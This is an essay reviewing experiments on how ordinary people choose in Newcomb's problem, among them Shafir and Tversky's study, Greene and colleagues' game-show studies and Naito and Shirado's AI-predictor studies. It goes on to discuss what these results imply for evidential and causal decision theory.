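Polls show what people choose but rarely why. Experimenters can fix the wording, check that people understand the payoffs and change one detail at a time, but they have so far made limited use of these methods with Newcomb's problem. Their results vary even more than those of the polls, with the share of one-boxers ranging from nine in ten to less than a third.

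### Quasi-magical thinking

Kenneth MacCrimmon and Stig Larsson ran the first controlled study in 1979, and 17 of their 19 participants took one box. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* points out that these people may have thought their choice could influence the earlier prediction, which would require backward causation.

The psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky tried to remove this doubt in *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992). Their predictor was a fictitious computer program that based its forecasts on an existing database. One box held 20 points for certain, and the other held either 250 or nothing. The program had supposedly been right about 92 percent of one-boxers and 83 percent of two-boxers. At those rates, one-boxing is worth 0.92 × 250 = 230 points on average, and two-boxing is worth 20 + 0.17 × 250 = 62.5. Of the 40 participants, 26 (65 percent) took one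 box. With a group this small, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points.

Shafir and Tversky held that without backward causation there is no reason to take one box. They attributed the majority's choice to quasi-magical thinking, in which people act as if they could change something they know they can't, such as whether the program has already put points in a box. Tversky and George Quattrone had found something similar in 1984. According to Ayala Arad, participants in that experiment believed they were taking a medical test and chose actions that would signal a strong heart, although those actions could not affect their health.

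Shafir and Tversky also linked the choice to a wider failure to think through each possible case. In an example from the encyclopedia article *Non-consequential reasoning*, people will play a gamble a second time if they know they won or know they lost the first round, but not if they don't yet know the result. One-boxers may be doing the same. Many would presumably take both boxes if they could see the points, or see that there were none, but take only one when they can't.

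The diagnosis of quasi-magical thinking assumes that one-boxing has no better justification. But someone who accepts the expected-utility argument would also one-box, so we can't conclude from the 65 percent figure that 65 percent of people think quasi-magically. The philosopher John Leslie (1991) defended this kind of reasoning by imagining an exact double of himself in another half of the universe. If Leslie throws a stone, his double is bound to throw one too. He called this "quasi-causing" and thought it as good as real causation for getting things done. His case differs from Shafir and Tversky's experiment because his double had to match him, while their program was sometimes wrong.

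Shafir and Tversky's task may not have met all the conditions for a true Newcomb problem that Neal (2026) sets out in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*. One condition, which is hard to guarantee in practice, is that nothing players know about themselves should change how likely they think the prediction is to be right. A participant who felt unlike other people could reasonably doubt that a program working from a database would be right about them 92 percent of the time.

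### Two studies with opposite majorities

Preston Greene, Andrew Latham, Kristie Miller and Michael Nielsen published the two studies in *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* (*Synthese*, 2024). They replaced the boxes with a game show in which the host offers the contestant $1,000. A machine has already predicted whether the contestant will take it, and if it predicted a refusal, the show has paid $1 million into the contestant's bank account. The machine has made two million predictions without a mistake. Refusing the $1,000 amounts to one-boxing, and taking it to two-boxing. Participants did not see the arguments for either choice.

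| | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| How the machine predicts | Not explained | From information it collects before the contestant arrives |
| Comprehension questions about the game | Two, both about correct predictions | Four, to cover wrong predictions too |
| Recruitment platform | Amazon Mechanical Turk | Prolific |
| People recruited | 343 | 320 |
| People excluded | 244 (71%) | 228 (71%) |
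| One-boxers | 84 of 99 (85%) | 31 of 92 (34%) |
| Two-boxers | 15 of 99 (15%) | 61 of 92 (66%) |

The share of one-boxers fell by 51 points. The drop is too large to be due to chance, since the margin of error for the difference is about 12 points. But three things changed at once, and the researchers did not test them separately.

Greene and colleagues think the comprehension questions mattered most. Shafir and Tversky had also explained where the predictor got its information, and most of their participants still took one box. The questions in the first study covered only what happens when the machine is right, which may have drawn attention to the two outcomes that make one-boxing look good. The questions in the second also covered what happens when the machine is wrong, so participants had to imagine refusing the $1,000 and finding no million in the bank, or taking it and finding the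 million there anyway.

According to the researchers, people tacitly treat a very strong correlation as a causal connection. They may not believe that refusing $1,000 today can put money in the bank yesterday, but when a machine has a perfect record, they choose as if it could. The questions about wrong predictions counter this tendency by showing that the money is either in the account or not. The tendency resembles quasi-magical thinking, except that it comes from an ordinary rule of thumb that usually works.

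The explanation is plausible, but the studies don't establish it. The comparison with Shafir and Tversky relies on 40 people who played for different prizes in a different setting. Questions about errors might simply have made the machine seem less reliable, and they may have changed who was left in the sample. Someone who could not imagine the machine being wrong would probably have failed the second study's test and been excluded. The proportion excluded was almost the same both times, which counts a little against this, though the participants came from different platforms.

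The platform could matter too. *Investigating an alternate form of the cognitive reflection test* cites a survey of 300 Mechanical Turk workers in which more than half had encountered the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem about cooperation, in earlier research. The first study accepted only workers with at least 1,000 approved tasks, and nobody knows how many of them had seen Newcomb's problem before.

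The exclusions also make it hard to apply either result to the public. The 61 two-boxers were only 19 percent of the people recruited for the second study. Some of those excluded may have understood the game show, because participants also had to answer four questions about an unrelated story involving a pill. The published list of questions for the second study prints one question twice and omits the case in which the machine correctly predicts that the contestant will take the $1,000. If this is more than a misprint, participants never had to work out the usual result of two-boxing.

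### Choosing two boxes and hoping for one

After participants had chosen, the researchers asked them to imagine waking up after a night out, unable to remember their choice, and to say which choice they would prefer to learn they had made. James Joyce, a philosopher who defends causal decision theory, distinguishes an act's "efficacy", or what it brings about, from its "auspiciousness", or how good it would be as news. Taking the $1,000 is more effective, but a causal decision theorist would rather learn that they had refused it. That would be better news, because someone who refused is almost certainly a millionaire.

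Most two-boxers instead preferred to learn that they had taken the $1,000 (9 of 15 in the first study and 56 of 61 in the second). Greene and colleagues conclude that ordinary two-boxers generally don't distinguish between what they want to do and what they want to hear, so this distinction can't explain their choice.

The finding weakens any claim that two-boxers among the public have worked out the philosophers' reasoning for themselves, though it doesn't show that they couldn't. They had just made a choice, and may have taken the follow-up question as an invitation to stand by it. They may also have applied the dominance argument to the new question. If the bank balance is already fixed, a person who took the $1,000 has $1,000 more, so learning that they took it seems like better news. This is a mistake because it ignores what the news would reveal about the balance.

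The researchers used the pill story to test another possible explanation. Many people prefer their pains to be in the past and their pleasures in the future, even when this makes their lives worse overall. Two-boxers also disregard something that has already happened, so the researchers expected them to have this bias more often, but they found no link in either study. In the second, 38 percent of two-boxers and 42 percent of one-boxers showed the bias.

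### Playing for real money

The newest experiments paid people according to their choices. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) offered participants a certain $1 and a possible $3. The $3 depended on whether an "AI system" had supposedly filled a box or left it empty after predicting their choice, though no AI actually made a prediction. The instructions stated that the contents could no longer change, and participants had to pass a comprehension check. They were not told how accurate the system was.

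Most people in both studies took two boxes. In the first, 41 of 100 took one box. In the second, 45 percent took one box after only reading about the AI, and 42 percent did after eight exchanges with a chatbot that the researchers had told to make participants feel understood and predicted.

A control group played for the same prizes, but a random device decided what went into the box. Anyone in this group who took one box gave up a dollar for nothing, yet 26 percent did so in the first study and 15 percent in the second. Some people evidently take one box out of confusion or for reasons unrelated to prediction. Poll respondents who take one box probably include such people too, but polls have no control group to estimate how many. The AI label raised one-boxing by 15 to 30 percentage points.

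In the second study, participants also estimated how often the AI would foresee their choice. The average was about 62 percent, and one-boxers and two-boxers gave similar figures. This is a puzzle for the view that one-boxers follow the expected-utility argument. With these prizes, and equal accuracy c for both choices, one-boxing is worth 3c dollars and two-boxing 1 + 3(1 − c), so one-boxing is worth more only if c is above two-thirds. At 62 percent, one-boxing is worth $1.86 and two-boxing $2.14. Some individuals will have trusted the AI more, but the typical one-boxer seems to have given up money according to both the expected-utility and dominance arguments.

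Naito and Shirado suggest that one-boxers treat their own choice as evidence of what the AI predicted, and they don't call this irrational. The average estimates don't fit that account well. They also don't fit well with the explanation that people treat correlation as cause. That explanation requires a very strong correlation, and these participants had no track record to go on. Neither paper reports asking participants directly whether they thought their choice could affect the money.

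Another of their studies gave 303 people everyday scenarios. In one, a company has already decided whether to make a job offer, based on a prediction of whether the applicant will interview elsewhere, and the applicant must decide whether to turn down another interview. Across the scenarios, 27 percent made the one-boxer's choice when an AI had made the prediction, 37 percent when a human expert had, and 11 percent when there was no prediction. These choices were hypothetical, but they suggest that the effect doesn't depend on a belief in unusually powerful machines.

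In the last study, 201 people played five rounds and saw the result each time. For half of them, the AI always predicted two-boxing, so anyone who took one box got nothing. One-boxing declined in this group, but 31 percent still chose it in the final round. Experience moves people toward two-boxing in such a game, though a predictor that always makes the same prediction is very different from Newcomb's.

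### From a one-boxing majority to evidential decision theory

Greene and colleagues criticize the argument that the popularity of one-boxing supports evidential decision theory. The argument has three premises: that most people one-box, that one-boxing reveals an evidential intuition, and that an intuition most people share is a reason to adopt a theory that agrees with it.

The premise about what one-boxing reveals is doubtful, because people can one-box for other reasons. Functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed, recommends one-boxing because the prediction depends on the same reasoning procedure that produces the choice. In *The philosopher's paradox*, Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019) argue for one-boxing because they think a rational person's intentions and decisions should be consistent with each other over time. They compare this to a golf swing, which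 needs a follow-through after the club has hit the ball.

Dilip Ninan's "Illusions of Influence in Newcomb's Problem" (2014) made a more direct attack, using medical cases with the same structure. In the best-known case, a gene causes both a taste for smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Giving up smoking would be good news about one's genes but would not prevent the disease, and most people see no point in it. Ninan argued that if evidential reasoning really moved one-boxers, they should feel some inclination to give up smoking here too. Quattrone and Tversky's experiment poses a problem for this argument, because its participants did choose actions for the sake of a good diagnosis. But what people do when their own health seems to be at stake may differ from what they would call sensible on reflection.

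Ninan also had another explanation for the appeal of one-boxing. Anyone facing such a predictor should leave some room for the possibility that the choice does affect the contents. Say a player gives this a probability of q, and that the choice would then settle the matter completely. One-boxing gains $999,000 if the influence is real and loses $1,000 if it isn't. Causal decision theory therefore favors one-boxing when

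q × $999,000 > (1 − q) × $1,000

which holds when q is greater than 0.001. A one-in-a-thousand doubt is about the least one would expect from a person who has just heard of a nearly infallible predictor. So a vote for one box in the *Guardian* or Veritasium polls could easily come from a causal reasoner who was not quite sure of the rules.

The doubt needed to justify taking one box equals the smaller prize divided by the larger one. It was 8 percent in Shafir and Tversky's game and one-third in Naito and Shirado's. Ninan's explanation is therefore much weaker for the dollar games, where over 40 percent still took one box. Those players would need to take seriously the idea that their choice could influence what was in the box, or have some other motive.

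Shared intuitions may not support a theory, because psychologists have found that people make systematic mistakes in many kinds of decision, and a popular answer may be one of those mistakes. Arif Ahmed's *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem* gives an example from Newcomb's problem itself. Many people feel that it matters whether the predictor is infallible or only very reliable, as Nozick tentatively did in Gardner's column. Ahmed, a one-boxer, argues that this feeling is irrational and comes from a well-known cognitive illusion.

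*How to not do decision theory backwards*, a 2026 essay on LessWrong, objects to using verdicts about particular cases to justify a decision theory, even as fallible evidence to be weighed against general principles. People's verdicts differ, so the method seems to imply that there is no single correct theory. The objection also applies to two-boxers, who rely on the intuition that it would be absurd to choose a career for what it reveals about one's father, or to give up harmless smoking. If a majority's intuition about the boxes counts for nothing, two-boxers need to explain why intuitions about these other cases count for more.

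In *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), Nozick instead took the pull of both arguments as a reason to give weight to both kinds of reasoning in a single theory. A weighted average illustrates the idea. With a 99 percent accurate predictor, one-boxing is ahead by $979,000 on the evidential calculation and behind by $1,000 on the causal one, so it wins overall if the evidential side has more than about 0.1 percent of the weight. If the open box held $900,000, one-boxing would be ahead by only $80,000 on the evidential calculation and behind by $900,000 on the causal one, so the evidential side would need more than about 92 percent. This fits Nozick's expectation that nearly all one-boxers would switch in that case. But the proposal still assumes that feeling both pulls is a reason to think both kinds of reasoning are legitimate, which is the premise in dispute.

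Greene and colleagues reject the remaining premise, that most people one-box. Their second study shows that one-boxers are not always the majority, but it is weak evidence that most people two-box, since it had only 92 participants and used one wording. Their explanation is a stronger objection to the inference than their count, because if people one-box because they tacitly treat the choice as a cause, even a large one-boxing majority would not reveal an evidential intuition.

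### From causal decision theory to a mistaken public

The other inference starts from theory. If causal decision theory is correct, people should take both boxes, so if most people take only one, most people choose wrongly. Evidential decision theorists reject causal decision theory, but some philosophers who accept it still resist this conclusion.

Wolfgang Spohn has argued that causal decision theorists should take one box. Neal reports that Spohn treats the decision as made before the prediction, since thinking about the boxes only brings out a view the player already held. Neal replies that people can reconsider a view and reach a quite different one. Huw Price and Yang Liu, in an essay that Spencer reviews, question what counts as a cause. If causation is subjective, taking one box can count as causing the million to be there, and causal and evidential decision theory agree. It can't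 count as a cause on an objective view, but Price and Liu find it mysterious why causation in that sense should decide what is rational.

Neal defends two-boxing for any predictor that could be built today, such as one that sorts people by age, education and simple brain measurements. Such a predictor would easily be accurate enough for causal and evidential decision theory to disagree. But Neal argues that a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the player's thoughts, and that if the simulation is conscious, players can't tell whether they are real or simulated. A simulated player who takes one box causes the million to go into the real player's box, so even causal decision theory recommends one-boxing. By this reasoning, the contestants who faced a machine with two million correct predictions might have had a good causal reason to refuse the $1,000.

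Slezak (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*, argues that the problem has no right answer. He compares it to Escher's endless staircase and argues that players are really trying to outguess themselves, because the predictor mirrors their own choice. On this view, people's answers are not evidence of how rational they are. Neal's ordinary predictors are a good reply, because they involve no paradox and the two arguments still conflict. Slezak could answer that they leave out the strange link between choice and prediction that makes the original puzzling.

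Greene and colleagues make a more modest defense of the public. They argue that one-boxers look wrong only because they assume their choice affects the money, and that one-boxing would be correct if it did. On this view, one-boxers reason well from a factual mistake, since the problem is meant to rule out any such effect. The defense also depends on counting a tacit rule of thumb as an assumption. Someone who would deny that the choice affects the money, but takes one box anyway, is not acting on their own beliefs about causation.

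The researchers suggest that ordinary people's judgments are in line with causal decision theory. But two-boxers can have other motives, just as one-boxers can. In a LessWrong discussion, *A survey of polls on Newcomb's problem*, one commenter suspected that many two-boxers just think they can fool the predictor. Another replied that academic decision theorists know they can't and still mostly take both boxes. The suspicion is harder to dismiss for the public. Someone who takes both boxes hoping to be the first person the predictor gets wrong is counted as a two-boxer, whether or not they have thought about what their choice can cause.
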